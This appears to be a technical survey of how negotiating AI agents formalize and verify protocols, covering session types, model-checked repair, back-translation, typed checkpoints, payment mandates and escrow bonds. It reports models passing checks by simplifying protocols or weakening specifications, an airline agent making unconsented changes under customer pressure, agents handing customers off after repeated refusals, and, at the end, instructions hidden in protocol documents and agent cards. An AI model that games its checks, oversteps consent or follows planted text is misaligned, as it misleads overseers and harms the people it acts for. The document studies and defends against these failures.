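Every accepted workflow ran to completion, as the theorem guarantees. All the wrong ones replaced only the division by 0, which gives −10. This mistake can occur only when x is 3, so GPT-4.1 got that version right in only one of five runs. Its workflows were well formed, and its endpoints followed them exactly, but it had misread the scope of one English sentence. "Quotes 40 for the filters" could fail in the same way. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents*, a survey from November 2026, also interprets the result as showing a "remaining semantic obligation".

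Passing the check on the first attempt did not show that a model had read the text correctly. GPT-4.1 mini failed its first attempt in every run but ended with more correct answers than GPT-4.1, although ten runs are too few to rank the two models.

These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones write valid workflows much more easily. In Bollig's small test with GPT-6 Astra, all six workflows eventually worked. The type checker will therefore reject fewer and fewer drafts, and a larger share of the remaining errors will be ones it cannot detect.

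### Repairing a protocol with counterexamples

In a larger test, *TraceFix* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave Claude Opus 4.6 English descriptions of 48 tasks for teams of three to seven agents, such as running a drug laboratory or building software. The descriptions listed the agents, the shared equipment and the channels, but not who should wait for whom. Claude first wrote a list of permitted messages and resources, then a program for each agent in PlusCal, a notation for concurrent algorithms. The model checker TLC explored every order of events and every choice, with at most three messages waiting in each channel by default. If TLC found a violation, it returned the run that led to it, and Claude used that run to repair the program.

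All 48 protocols eventually passed. Thirty passed on the first attempt, including only 4 of the 16 hardest, and none needed more than four repairs. Every check took less than a minute, including the one for the largest protocol, which had 7.7 million states. Agents could therefore run such a check right after negotiating, with little delay.

Of the 29 repairs, 20 fixed deadlocks. A typical deadlock occurred when an agent left too early. In an example from Xia and colleagues, a reviewer exits after giving three approvals, but a developer whose build has failed needs another review and waits for it forever. In the repaired version, the reviewer stays until every developer has reported that it is done.

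The repair loop can also settle questions that the parties should decide. If a model wrote the filter trade so that each side waited for the other to act first, the checker would return a run that stops after "accept". The model could then put either payment or dispatch first, and both versions would pass. Its choice would determine which company bears the risk, which the companies had not agreed on. An agent that uses a repair loop should therefore send every change to the order of events back to both sides.

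Xia and colleagues observed five repairs after checks ran out of time. The model could make the protocol pass by simplifying it, for example by removing retries, but the simpler protocol sometimes no longer did everything the task required.

### When the agents stray from a good protocol

In ZipperGen, a model can't send a message out of order, because generated code does the sending. TraceFix instead puts each agent's verified program into its prompt and relies on the model to follow it. Xia and colleagues compared several ways of running the agents, using GPT-5 mini in simulated versions of the 48 tasks, with 432 runs for each:

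| Arrangement | Runs that met every objective | Runs that got stuck |
|---|---|---|
| Verified program in the prompt, plus a monitor for undeclared messages | 81.5% | 8.8% |
| Verified program in the prompt only | 69.7% | 21.1% |
| A mediator performs every coordination step | 44.7% | 4.5% |
| Free conversation in a chat room | 29.3% | 32.6% |

The monitor checks that a message is on the list, but not that it comes at the right time. The remaining deadlocks came from agents that took steps in the wrong order, which a monitor built from a session type would block. The mediator allowed the fewest deadlocks, but it couldn't adapt when a tool failed unexpectedly, so many runs stopped just short of the goal. A strictly enforced agreement between companies needs explicit branches for failures such as a late truck, or the order will be abandoned.

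Free conversation did badly partly because the agents in the chat room had no locks to stop them from using the same equipment at once. A fairer test of verification kept the monitor and changed only the protocol. On 15 tasks, agents got stuck in 31.1% of runs with a protocol that had failed the check and in 14.1% of runs with the repaired version. These agents all worked for one team from one description, so the experiment doesn't show how well a model would formalize an agreement between two companies.

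### How often translations miss the meaning

Most of the evidence on faithfulness comes from mathematics, program specifications and law, where researchers have been translating English into formal languages for years. This evidence consistently shows that a valid translation can have the wrong meaning.

*Beyond Compilation* (2026) studied translations of mathematical statements into Lean. Lean accepted 87.2% of one agent's translations, but only 57.7% of all its translations also passed an evaluation of their meaning. Human reviewers attributed 23.8 points of that 29.5-point gap to real translation errors, and the rest largely reflects an overly strict evaluation. Seeing Lean's error messages helped the agent more than any other tool. However, nearly half of the additional translations that Lean then accepted failed the evaluation of meaning, much as the simplified protocols in TraceFix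 passed the checker without doing what was requested.

Newer models translate more accurately. When GPT-5.2 graded translations by two models released after it, it rejected 54, but a review classified only 4 of those as translation errors, so the grader was making most of the mistakes.

*Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (2026) lists typical errors: a model misuses the formal language, claims more than the text does, assumes the most common case, or forgets a condition. It adds that an ambiguous sentence may have no single formal equivalent. "Quotes 40 for the filters" has two reasonable translations, and even a perfect model would have to ask which one the supplier meant.

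Some clauses of an agreement may also be impossible to formalize. The pipeline in *Towards an Agentic LLM-based Approach to Requirement Formalization from Unstructured Specifications* (2026) splits a document into single requirements, sets aside those that no checker could verify against the system's model, and translates the rest. In a filter contract, it would translate "the buyer pays within thirty days" but set aside "both sides will act in good faith." The parties should at least receive a list of the clauses that the formal protocol leaves out.

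### Translating back

One way to test a translation into a formal specification is to turn it back into English. *claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026) does this with two models. The first describes the specification in plain English without seeing the original request, and the second compares this description with the request. Seeing the request could bias the first model's reading. If the request was to sort a list, for example, the model might overlook that the specification never requires sorting.

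In one of their examples, the request was to remove the first element of a list. The specification looked plausible, but it removed the last element instead. The blind description included this mistake, so the comparison exposed it. Formal verification would not have helped, because all 182 faulty program specifications in the benchmark came with code that provably satisfied them.

The benchmark has 3,234 pairs of requests and specifications in four formal languages. Amster and colleagues scored each method by averaging the share of faithful pairs it accepted and the share of unfaithful pairs it rejected. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge, claimcheck scored between 87.9% and 93.1%, depending on the language. A single call that showed the same model both texts scored between 79.6% and 84.0%, or up to 88.9% when it included a list of harmless rewrites and common errors. Claimcheck's advantage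 almost disappeared with the strongest judge, Gemini 3.7 Flash, which scored above 91% in a single call. Blind back-translation may therefore add little to a single call as models improve.

The benchmark contains single theorems and short program specifications. Most of the unfaithful examples were made by deliberately introducing errors into one side. Amster and colleagues say they did not test texts whose meaning depends on their structure. A protocol is such a text, because its meaning depends heavily on the order of its lines.

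Two negotiating agents can also send the back-translated English description to both companies, and each can compare it with what it wanted. The description "the buyer pays 40 for each box of ten" contains a detail missing from the original, and either company can object to it. A judge that compares only the two texts might accept the detail as a fair reading of a vague sentence.

### Comparing independent translations

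*Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett, 2026) replaces the judge with a solver, a program that can determine whether two logical formulas are equivalent. The method translates a rule into logic, the logic back into English, and that English into logic again. If the solver finds that the two formulas are not equivalent, at least one step has changed the meaning. A model then looks for the first faulty step and repairs only that step and the ones after it.

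The test covered 150 Texas traffic rules and 77 wildlife rules, using Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2. Before any repair, the two formulas matched for 45% to 67% of the rules, depending on the model and the area of law. After repair, they matched for 79% to 86%. When Claude diagnosed the faults in GPT-5.2's translations, the match rate rose to 91% for traffic rules and 95% for wildlife rules.

A match is evidence that the translation is faithful, but not proof. A separate language model compared each original rule with its back-translation. It found a contradiction or no clear connection in about 16% of the rules whose formulas matched and 29% of those whose formulas didn't. That model makes mistakes too, so only the difference between the figures is very informative. The method can also miss wrong guesses about ambiguous rules. If the first translation turns "40 for the filters" into 40 per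 filter, the English version will say "40 per filter", and the second translation will repeat the guess.

Two companies can avoid this particular blind spot because there are two of them. Each can have its own model translate the original agreement, without seeing the other's version, and a solver can compare the results:

```
Supplier's version:   total = 40 × n
Buyer's version:      total = 40 × (n / 10)
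```

The solver would report that the formulas differ and give an example, such as an order of 100 filters that costs 4,000 in one version and 400 in the other. The joint tests in the Agent Network Protocol would find this only if somebody thought to compare totals, while a solver searches for a difference on its own. But if both companies' models make the same guess, the solver will find no difference. Using two different models should make that less likely.

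Both versions also need the same vocabulary, or the solver cannot compare them. For the Texas rules, the researchers supplied a shared list of nearly 200 terms, which they sketched by hand, expanded with a model and then edited. The rules that no kind of repair fixed tended to have no suitable term in the list or to contain nested conditions, exceptions, or limits that depended on something else. Commercial agreements contain many such clauses ("free delivery above fifty boxes, unless the order is urgent"), so they may be harder to formalize than the simple filter order suggests.

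### Showing both parties sample runs

Few buyers can read a formula in temporal logic, but most can say whether a particular sequence of events would be acceptable. *Automating Requirements Formalization* (Mendoza, Mavridou and colleagues, 2026) presents ARTEMIS, a tool that relies on this ability. A model breaks a requirement into parts and proposes several formal readings of each. The tool then looks for a short sequence of events that about half of the readings allow and the rest forbid. It asks the user whether that sequence should be allowed, and either answer eliminates about half of the readings.

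One example is an aircraft requirement to "latch an autopilot pullup", which doesn't specify when the maneuver should start or how long it should last. ARTEMIS had nine readings of this phrase and needed three questions to find the right one. An older method that compares two readings at a time might need eight. The number of questions generally grows with the logarithm of the number of readings. This doesn't hold if no two readings allow the same run, because each rejected run then rules out only one reading. For requirements with more than ten readings, ARTEMIS reduced the user's effort by a factor of 2.5 on average.

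The two ambiguities in the filter trade give four readings, so two questions would settle them:

1. The supplier quotes 40, and the buyer orders 100 filters and pays 400. Has the buyer paid in full?
2. The buyer has accepted but has not paid. Must the supplier ship now?

ARTEMIS was designed for one expert, whose answer determines the meaning. Here, both companies should answer separately before either sees the other's reply. If the supplier answers "no" to the first question and the buyer answers "yes", they learn before any money moves that they had not agreed on the price.

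This seems the most promising of the tests for agents that are strangers, because its questions are about consequences and its users don't need a shared formal vocabulary. But it can't cover a reading that no model proposed. If every candidate assumes a price per filter, no sample run will involve boxes. And an agent that answers without consulting its owner gives only its own reading. For a large purchase, it would make sense to put the questions to a person, who could answer both in a minute.

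### Proofs that agents could supply

Even if the protocol is well formed and both sides accept its meaning, the buyer still has to trust that the supplier's program follows it. The supplier's agent could send its code with a machine-checkable proof that the code follows the protocol. George Necula developed this idea, *proof-carrying code*, in the 1990s for running software from untrusted sources. The buyer doesn't have to trust the model that wrote the proof, because a small fixed program checks every step.

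Models can now do much of the work that made such proofs laborious. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, describes systems in which a model writes code in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, and adds the conditions the code must satisfy. The verifier checks that the code meets these conditions before the program is compiled. The survey contrasts this with asking a model to review a plan. Such a review offers no such guarantee, because a model that produces an unsafe plan can also produce a justification for it.

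For the order of messages, agents that share a ZipperGen workflow hardly need individual proofs. Projection is a fixed procedure, so each company can run it on the same workflow and get the same programs, and the general theorem applies to all of them. Li and colleagues similarly let any model propose a replacement type and rely on a checker to accept it. Individual proofs would be more useful for what happens inside the opaque actions. A specification of the buyer's payment code might read:

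```
method pay(n: int, price: int, perBox: bool) returns (amount: int)
  requires n % 10 == 0
  ensures perBox  ==> amount == price * (n / 10)
  ensures !perBox ==> amount == price * n
```

`requires` states what must hold when the code starts, and `ensures` states what it must deliver. These conditions require the code to multiply by the right quantity, which a session type does not.

A proof guarantees only the statement it proves. If a model left out the last line, code that paid nothing whenever the price was per filter would still pass. Such errors are common. Amster and colleagues recount that researchers who built a benchmark for AI-written verified code read its specifications by hand and found that about a tenth were too weak and another sixth were badly translated. AlphaVerus checks for weak specifications by trying to satisfy each one with a trivial program, because a model rewarded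 for verified code will otherwise learn to weaken the specification. The buyer should therefore write the statement itself, or derive it from the agreed workflow, and accept only the proof from the supplier.

If a model writes the supplier's messages, a proof can cover only the program around the model. The supplier would also have to show its code to the buyer or to someone the buyer trusts. Even then, the proof applies to the code the supplier sent, and the supplier's server may be running a different program.

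## Typed checkpoints inside free conversation

Most sentences in a negotiation don't move money or goods. The filter buyer's agent can ask about sizes, complain about the price and propose delivery on Friday, and its owner has lost nothing even if the agent misunderstands half the answers. Three steps are different: the buyer accepts a quote, the buyer pays, and the supplier ships. A *typed checkpoint* is a point in a free conversation that an agent can pass only with a message or action that has a fixed schema, and only after ordinary code has checked a precondition. If the two companies put payment before shipment, they could use these three:

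| Checkpoint | Fixed fields | Precondition |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance | Order number, number of filters, price, unit, total | The supplier has issued a quote with the same values, and the total follows from the other fields. |
| Payment | Order number, amount | The buyer has accepted this order and not yet paid for it, and the amount equals the accepted total. |
| Shipment | Order number, address, receipt | The money for this order has arrived. |

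A session type can describe the mixture of talk and checkpoints:

```
Buyer  =  μt. ⊕{say:    !text; ?text; t,
                order:  !int; ?quote; ⊕{accept:  !money; ?date; end,

decline: t},
                leave:  end}
```

Here `quote` is a record with a price, a unit and a total. The buyer's agent can exchange any number of sentences under `say`, ask for a formal quote, and go back to talking if it declines the quote. The sentence "40 works for us if you can ship by Friday" caused a deadlock earlier because the supplier's model had to decide whether it was an acceptance. Now the sentence arrives under `say`, where nothing counts as an acceptance. Both companies have to adopt that rule in advance, since a person reading the sentence might well take it as a deal.

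### What the three checkpoints guarantee

Suppose the checks run in ordinary code and neither company has another way to pay or ship. Then four statements hold in every run, whatever the models write to each other:

- The buyer never pays without an accepted quote.
- The buyer never pays an amount other than the accepted total.
- The buyer never pays twice for one order.
- The supplier never ships before the money arrives.

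These are all safety properties. The buyer's company can enforce the first three at its own payment tool, and the supplier's company can enforce the fourth at its own shipping system, so neither has to trust the other's model.

The price ambiguity becomes harder to miss. The supplier has to enter a unit and code calculates the total, so a price of 40 per filter comes to 4,000. A buyer's agent that expected to pay 400 would have to accept that figure explicitly. It still might, because a model that has misunderstood the price may not check the total carefully. The buyer's company would therefore be wise to set a spending cap or require a person's approval at the same checkpoint.

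Nothing makes the agents reach a checkpoint, so they could exchange `say` messages forever. The buyer also has no assurance that the supplier will ship after taking the money, or that a dispatch date is true. An agent can also do damage without passing a checkpoint, for example by telling the supplier the highest price its owner would pay.

### Concordat

In some programming languages, the operations available on an object depend on its state, so a program can read a file only while the file is open. This is called *typestate*. Sikaroudi (2026), in *Concordat*, applies the idea to agents with a small Python library. In its notation, the filter buyer might look like this:

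```
class FilterBuyer(Agent):
    final = {"paid", "dropped"}

    @tool(when="start", then={True: "quoted", False: "start"})
    def request_quote(self, n: int) -> bool: ...

    @human(when="quoted", approve="approved", reject="dropped")
    def approve_order(self) -> str:
        return f"Pay {self.total} for {self.n} filters?"

    @tool(when="approved", then="paid")
    def pay(self) -> str: ...
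```

The lines that begin with `@` give the state in which each step is legal and the state it leads to. When a developer defines the class, Concordat checks that the agent can reach every state from the start and that every state has a legal route to a final one. The agent therefore never enters a state from which it cannot legally finish, although the model may still stop before reaching a final state.

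On each turn, Concordat offers the model only the tools that are legal in the current state. The payment tool isn't on the model's list until a person has approved the order. If the model tries to call it anyway, the library returns an error and the payment code never runs. ContrAgent and the session monitors reject a bad action after the model has chosen it, while Concordat mostly prevents the model from choosing it. In the first live run, a model treated an earlier result as unreliable because the tool that had produced it was no longer on the list. Sikaroudi then added a line to the prompt explaining that the available tools change, and made each tool result end with the actions now allowed.

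Human approval is an ordinary step in the protocol. The model can request it, but only an approver supplied by the application can answer, and approval and refusal lead to different states. Each agent can also have a budget of tokens, tool calls and dollars, which it must split with any agent it hands work to. A run ends when any limited amount runs out, which would have cut short the eleven-day exchange of clarifying questions that Ye and Tan describe.

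The protocol tracks only the names of steps. In Sikaroudi's refund example, the model supplies an amount when it proposes a refund and again when it asks for approval, and the protocol does not require the two to match. The filter version above avoids a mismatch because `approve_order` and `pay` both use the total stored with the quote instead of taking an amount from the model.

### Extending an agent without bypassing its checks

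A company may write one careful purchasing agent and let its departments extend it. In ordinary object-oriented programming, a department's subclass could add a tool that jumps straight to "paid". Concordat rejects such a subclass as soon as someone defines it. To check a subclass, Concordat ignores the steps it added and requires the remaining steps to form a run the original agent allows. The subclass can enter one of the original's states only when the original could be in that state at that point. If the check fails, the error message shows the subclass's shortcut beside the route the original requires. Steps that needed a person in the original must still need one in the subclass.

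So a department could add a stock check while an order is in "quoted", but not a tool called `pay_now` that leads from "start" to "paid". The rule is weaker than session subtyping in that the subclass doesn't have to offer every choice the original offered.

The check also uses only names. Under Sikaroudi's definition, a subclass could add a tool that pays the supplier and returns to "start" and still pass, because the check skips the new step and "start" is a state the original could still be in. So the check protects the order of the original agent's steps, but someone still has to notice that a new tool spends money.

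### The airline test

Sikaroudi tested Concordat on the 50 airline tasks of τ-bench, a benchmark in which a model plays a customer with a request. The airline's policy requires the agent to describe any change to a booking and get an explicit "yes" before making it. The Concordat agent had two states, "chatting" and "confirmed". It could look things up in both but could change the database only in "confirmed", which it entered when the customer's message contained "yes", "yep" or "yeah". Any other message from the customer returned it to "chatting".

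The benchmark's customers are cooperative, so Sikaroudi told them to push back the first time the agent asked them to confirm a change. A typical reply was "I already told you what I want, just do it and stop asking." They said yes only if the agent asked again, so an agent that asked twice could still complete every task.

| Model | Agent | Runs with an unconfirmed change | Tasks passed |
|---|---|---|---|
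| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Standard | 29 of 128 | 112 of 128 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Concordat | 0 of 128 | 105 of 128 |
| gpt-4.1 | Standard | 13 of 50 | 20 of 50 |
| gpt-4.1 | Concordat | 0 of 50 | 22 of 50 |

As Sikaroudi points out, the Concordat agent could only score zero violations, because the same keyword test for "yes" unlocked the tools and counted the violations. Its zeros are therefore very weak evidence. The informative results are the standard agent's violations and the small difference in task success. Sikaroudi read the customer's message before 49 of the flagged changes and found only two that came close to consent, both "go ahead".

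A keyword is also a crude test of consent, since it would accept "yes, but not that one". A yes unlocked all the tools that change bookings, so the agent could have described one change, received a yes, and made another. For real use, Sikaroudi recommends a structured confirmation such as a button.

With cooperative customers, neither Haiku agent broke the rule and both passed 44 of the 50 tasks. The written rule worked until customers pressured the agent, and the benchmark's scoring then missed most of the violations. In the first Haiku run under pressure, 8 of the 13 tasks with an unconfirmed change still received full marks because the database ended up as expected. In one gpt-4.1 run, however, the standard agent treated the customer's impatience as permission and created a booking the customer had never asked for.

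The drop from 112 to 105 passes with Haiku is not statistically significant, but the transcripts suggest a real cause. In 13 runs only the standard agent passed, and in 11 of those the Concordat agent had handed the customer to a human after repeated refusals. Sikaroudi added three sentences to the prompt, telling the agent to restate the change and ask again. With gpt-4.1 and the new prompt, the Concordat agent passed two more tasks than the standard one and transferred fewer customers. Since the model and the prompt changed together, the test can't separate their effects.

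These results come from one domain and two models, neither among the strongest. A stronger model might resist an impatient customer without the gate. But a company that relies on that resistance has to keep testing it against new kinds of pressure, while the gate doesn't depend on how the model responds to pressure.

### Rules about knowledge instead of order

Concordat's states put the steps in a sequence. Singh (2011), in *Information-Driven Interaction-Oriented Programming*, presented a language that has no sequences at all, the Blindingly Simple Protocol Language (BSPL). A BSPL protocol states only what a sender must know, and must not know, before it can send each message. Each item of information in a message has one of three marks:

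| Mark | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `in` | The sender must already know this value. |
| `out` | The sender must not know it yet, and sets it by sending the message. |
| `nil` | The sender must not know it, and does not set it. |

An item marked `key` identifies one order, and within that order every other item can have only one value. With the declarations left out, the filter trade looks like this:

```
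Buyer -> Supplier:    request[out ID key, out n]
Supplier -> Buyer:    quote[in ID key, in n, out price, out unit]
Buyer -> Supplier:    accept[in ID key, in price, in unit,
                             out address, out decision]
Buyer -> Supplier:    decline[in ID key, in price, out decision]
Buyer -> Supplier:    pay[in ID key, in price, in unit, in address,
                          out receipt]
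Supplier -> Carrier:  collect[in ID key, in address, in receipt, out pickup]
Carrier -> Buyer:     notice[in ID key, in pickup, out date]
```

The buyer can't both accept and decline, because both messages set `decision`. It can't pay before accepting, because `pay` needs an address that only `accept` sets. The supplier can't call the carrier before the buyer pays, because `collect` needs the receipt.

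The meaning of "pays on shipment" thus depends on which fact each side needs first. To make the supplier ship first, a designer would remove `in receipt` from `collect` and add `in date` to `pay`. If the designer only added `in date`, payment would require the dispatch date and collection would require the receipt, so neither could happen. The grammar of global types can't express this circular wait, but BSPL can, so the parties should run a verifier on a BSPL protocol before they use it. If neither message required the other, payment and collection could happen in either order, so the clause couldn't cause a deadlock, but it wouldn't protect either company.

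Projection can divide an ordered protocol among independent parties. Singh (2025) therefore overstates the case in the course slides *Social Computing and Decentralized AI* by arguing that control flow, such as branching, is natural inside one program but impossible between autonomous parties, because neither controls the other. Still, rules about knowledge have a practical advantage when messages arrive late or out of order.

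Suppose the supplier can withdraw a quote with a `rescind` message, and `accept` also has the mark `nil rescinded`. If the withdrawal arrives before the quote, the buyer's software records both and never offers the buyer the option to accept. But if the buyer accepts while the withdrawal is still in transit, the acceptance and the withdrawal are both valid, and the companies would need a further rule to settle that case.

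### Choosing from the messages on offer

*Kiko* (Christie, Singh and Chopra, 2023) turns BSPL into a way to program agents. An adapter records every message the agent sends or receives. From this record it works out which messages the agent may send now, and presents each one as a *form* with the known values filled in and the `out` values blank. After a quote arrives, for example, the buyer has one form for `accept` and one for `decline`. The programmer writes the code that chooses a form and fills in the blanks. If that code fills in both forms for the same order, the adapter sends neither.

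Christie and colleagues prove that agents built this way can reach only states that the protocol allows. They also prove the converse, that for any exchange the protocol allows, some decision code would produce it, provided the messages arrive. The proofs don't depend on how the code makes its choices, so a language model could make those choices instead, though it could still choose a bad message or none.

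*Ahoy*, by Joshi, Singh and Chopra, does this. The owner states a goal in ordinary language, such as buying an item within a budget and having it delivered to an address. Whenever a message or other event arrives, the software gives the model the history and the current forms. The model chooses which forms to use and fills them in, and Kiko's adapter checks the result before sending it.

Joshi and colleagues tried this with Claude Haiku 4.5 in a handful of scenarios. As a buyer, the agent asked for quotes on a pen, received offers of $5 and $4, and took the cheaper one in 20 seconds and 4 model calls. In another run it played a buyer in one protocol and a merchant in another at the same time, and exchanged 20 messages in 70 seconds without mixing up the details of the two. It chose express delivery when its owner wanted speed and standard delivery when its owner wanted the lowest cost. It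 also handled a trolley request that arrived during the pen order.

The model never produced a malformed message, and the adapter never had to reject one. This is encouraging for such a small model, since nobody had trained it on BSPL or written code for these protocols. But the scenarios were few and benign, they included no other system for comparison, and they never tested what the model does after a rejection. The agents also exchanged only messages that the protocol defined, so a designer would have to add a free-text message to let them haggle in English.

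*Strabo* (Christie, Singh and Chopra, 2026) tests the approach against the checkout part of Google's Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), an industry standard. The paper describes checkout in Langshaw, a language related to BSPL that also states which party has the right to set each value. In an order for filters, the buyer would set the quantity and the supplier would set the total.

Writing the formal version exposed assumptions that UCP leaves unstated. One is that the customer's agent will wait for an answer before sending its next request. If an agent changed an order and confirmed it without waiting, the merchant could process the confirmation first and ship the old order. Strabo's simpler version of the protocol avoids this because customers can't change a checkout; they have to cancel it and start another. The drawback is that an observer can't tell whether a customer who cancels is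 revising the order or has decided not to buy.

The Strabo agent completed checkouts with Google's sample merchant server. Its code had 97 lines, compared with 915 in Google's sample client, but Strabo also needed a 163-line program to translate between the two systems. Ordinary code made the agent's choices, and Christie and colleagues suggest only that a language model could make them in principle. They also say the test did not fully check conformance with UCP.

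### Payment mandates

All these tools run on one company's computers, so a supplier cannot check whether a person at the buyer's company approved an order. A checkpoint between organizations needs proof that outsiders can verify, such as a digital signature.

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google announced in September 2025, works this way. It leaves the shopping and haggling to the agents and fixes only how a person authorizes the purchase. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, the core specification, calls a signed authorization a *mandate*. A Checkout Mandate proves to the merchant that the agent may buy certain goods, and a Payment Mandate proves to the payment companies that it may pay for them. If a person is present, a purchase goes as follows:

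1. The merchant signs a record of the exact order.
2. The agent fills in both mandates, which include a hash of that record.
3. A screen that no language model controls shows the mandates to the person, who approves and signs them.
4. The merchant and the payment companies check the signatures and hashes before they go ahead.

The hash ties the approval to that exact order, so an approval for 400 can't authorize a payment of 4,000. This check is much stricter than the airline gate, where one "yes" allowed every change.

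A person who won't be present signs *open* mandates beforehand, which list constraints instead of an exact order. For the filters, the buyer's manager could allow one supplier, ten units of the catalog number for a box of ten, and at most 400 dollars. When the agent finds a suitable order, it signs *closed* mandates with its own key and sends them with the open ones. If the order comes to 4,000 dollars, the company that holds the buyer's card details refuses to release them, whatever the agents have told each other. AP2 requires ordinary code to do all these checks. If the supplier lists boxes and single filters separately, the catalog number also settles which of them the buyer is ordering.

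AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* treats every language model as a potential attacker because it assumes that nobody can reliably stop hidden instructions from hijacking one. The buyer's constraints limit how much a hijacked or confused agent can spend, but they don't ensure that it buys sensibly. If the merchant can't tell whether its goods meet those constraints, it can return an error that brings the person back to approve the exact order. This fallback is useful for agents that haven't dealt with each other before, though it loses some of the convenience of having an agent.

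A fixed schema doesn't prevent every misunderstanding about units. In AP2's own documentation, the limit on an amount must be a whole number of cents, but the example beside that rule has a maximum of 100.50. A program that read this as cents would cap the payment at about one dollar, while the person who wrote it presumably meant $100.50.

AP2 covers two of the three checkpoints in the filter trade. The merchant signs to signal that it will fulfill the order, but no step in AP2 checks that it does. The mandates and receipts can serve as evidence in a dispute, but the specification doesn't cover how to resolve one. It also doesn't cover the case where one shopping agent delegates its mandate to another.

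Google has since given AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that writes authentication standards. PYMNTS's *Google and Mastercard Contribute Agentic Commerce Standards to FIDO Alliance* reports that the alliance will develop it alongside Mastercard's Verifiable Intent framework. According to the FIDO Alliance, members from Mastercard and Visa chair the working group, so two of the networks that would have to check the mandates now have a lot of influence over their format.

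### A proposed contract for delivery

*PACT* (Sharma, 2026) proposes a checkpoint for the step that AP2 leaves out. It is one person's experimental draft, submitted to the IETF in September 2026. The buyer and seller both sign a machine-readable contract that states the price, the deadline, a test for the finished work, and the amount each owes the other if something goes wrong. A third party, the *facilitator*, holds the buyer's money and a deposit from the seller called a *bond*. By default, the facilitator pays the seller only after an independent verifier reports that the work has passed the agreed test. If the seller delivers nothing by the deadline, the facilitator returns the buyer's money and the seller forfeits some or all of its bond.

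Like any payment service that holds the buyer's money, the facilitator can enforce delivery or a refund. The verifier also checks whether the delivery is acceptable, which brings the guarantee closer to what the buyer wants.

The draft also specifies how large the bond must be. A seller that skips the work saves the cost of doing it. With probability q, someone detects and proves this in time, and the seller loses the unpaid part of the price and its bond. Let P be the price, B the bond and E any amount the seller receives before the verifier reports. If the work costs no more than the price, cheating doesn't pay as long as:

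```
q × (P − E + B)  ≥  P        or        B  ≥  P(1 − q)/q + E
```

Suppose the filters cost 4,000, the bond is 400, and the supplier gets nothing in advance. Then the detection rate q must be at least 4,000/4,400, or about 91%. If the buyer also paid 1,000 in advance, the supplier would risk at most 3,400, and no detection rate would be high enough. The facilitator must refuse a contract that fails this test. Checking every delivery makes q equal to 1, assuming the check never fails.

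The facilitator checks only the form of a delivery, such as whether the required evidence is present, and leaves its quality to the verifier. This works best for digital goods, because the delivery record must include a hash of the delivered data, and a box of filters doesn't have one. A filter supplier could submit only documents, perhaps a receipt signed by the carrier. The verifier would then be checking those documents, and a false receipt could still release the payment.

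A supplier that subcontracts still owes the buyer everything it promised. If it hires the carrier under a contract of the same kind and the carrier fails, the carrier's bond compensates the supplier. Under PACT, if the CO2 supplier waited endlessly for a collection slot, it would lose its bond, and the buyer would not lose its payment.

Sharma will count the experiment as a success if two independently built facilitators can settle contracts between different companies' software. Until then, PACT is a carefully argued design with no track record.

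### What strict formats cost

Requiring a model to fill in a form could make it worse at its job, either because it must also get the syntax right or because the form leaves no room for reasoning. The experiments with checkpoints show little sign of this. Haiku 4.5 filled in all its forms correctly in Ahoy, and the Concordat agents did about as well as the standard ones. But neither experiment compared the same step with and without a fixed format. The standard airline agent also used structured tool calls, so the airline test measured the effect of withholding tools, not the effect of the format.

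Checkpoints should keep any such drawback small, because the agent can reason and negotiate in prose and has to fill in a short form at only three points in the filter trade. Stricter control over the whole exchange can hurt performance. In TraceFix, for example, agents met every objective far less often when a mediator performed each coordination step than when they followed a verified program themselves.

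In the airline test with cooperative customers, the Concordat agent on Haiku cost $1.49 for the whole run, compared with $1.70 for the standard agent, probably because Concordat sends the model fewer tool descriptions on each turn. With gpt-4.1 under pressure, the Concordat agent cost more than the standard agent, $3.47 compared with $3.13, because asking customers a second time made the conversations longer.

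The larger drawback is probably that the form can't express some deals. A buyer might offer to take 60 filters now and the other 40 if the first lot fits. The agents can discuss this freely, but the acceptance form above has only one quantity and one total. They can ask their owners, negotiate a new form, or split the deal into two orders, which loses the condition that connects them.

### Who chooses the checkpoints for a new interface

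When two agents invent an interface, no engineer has marked which steps need a checkpoint. The agents could decide this themselves, but the checkpoints exist to restrain those same agents when they are confused or under pressure. An agent that has misunderstood a price may see no reason to check it, and the other side may prefer fewer checks.

A company can avoid most of this problem by attaching checkpoints to its own payment and shipping tools, which stay the same whatever interface its agent negotiates. Sikaroudi's airline protocol worked this way. The benchmark already marked which tools write to the database, and the adapter automatically required the confirmation before any of them ran, so nobody had to anticipate the conversations.

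This doesn't cover promises, because an agent can commit its company to an order before it calls any tool. Acceptance therefore needs a checkpoint even though no money moves. Joshi and colleagues suggest that an agent should ask a person before it makes a new commitment, but not each time it carries out an existing one. In the filter trade, the manager would approve the acceptance, and the payment that follows would need only an automatic comparison with the accepted total.

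The agents could still add checkpoints to a new interface, as long as they can't remove the ones their companies require. Concordat's inheritance check enforces roughly this rule, with the company's standard agent as the parent class and the newly negotiated behavior as the subclass. But the check would accept a new tool that spends money if it had an unfamiliar name, so the company should require a checkpoint for every new tool until a person decides otherwise.

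## When the other agent is hostile or self-interested

The supplier that wrote "quotes 40 for the filters" may have left out the unit by accident. But it could also have done so on purpose, shipped 100 filters to a buyer that expected to pay 400, and invoiced it for 4,000. In the failures described so far, both companies would have welcomed a correction, but here the supplier profits from the buyer's mistake and has a reason not to correct it.

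Security researchers traditionally assume an attacker who controls the network and can read, alter, replay or forge messages. *AgentRFC* (2026) adds attackers who plant instructions in text that a model will read, or who exaggerate what an agent can do. An ordinary trading partner can do both just by writing text, without breaking any encryption.

### Three ways to attack a negotiation

A protocol document is a good place to hide instructions because the receiving model reads it to follow it. An agent can try to treat an email as information and ignore any commands in it, but it can't do that with a document that is supposed to change its behavior. Other agents may also download the document later, along with anything hidden in it.

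The nearest real-world evidence comes from the cards on which A2A agents list their skills. Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales (2026), in *We Have All the Cards*, searched 36.1 million internet domains and found 310 valid cards. Two reviewers labeled 282 of them benign, 27 suspicious and one malicious. The malicious card included the claim that its agent, Einstein, "should be the top recommendation" for certain financial tools. The claim contained no command and read much like advertising, but its likely reader was a model choosing which agent to use.

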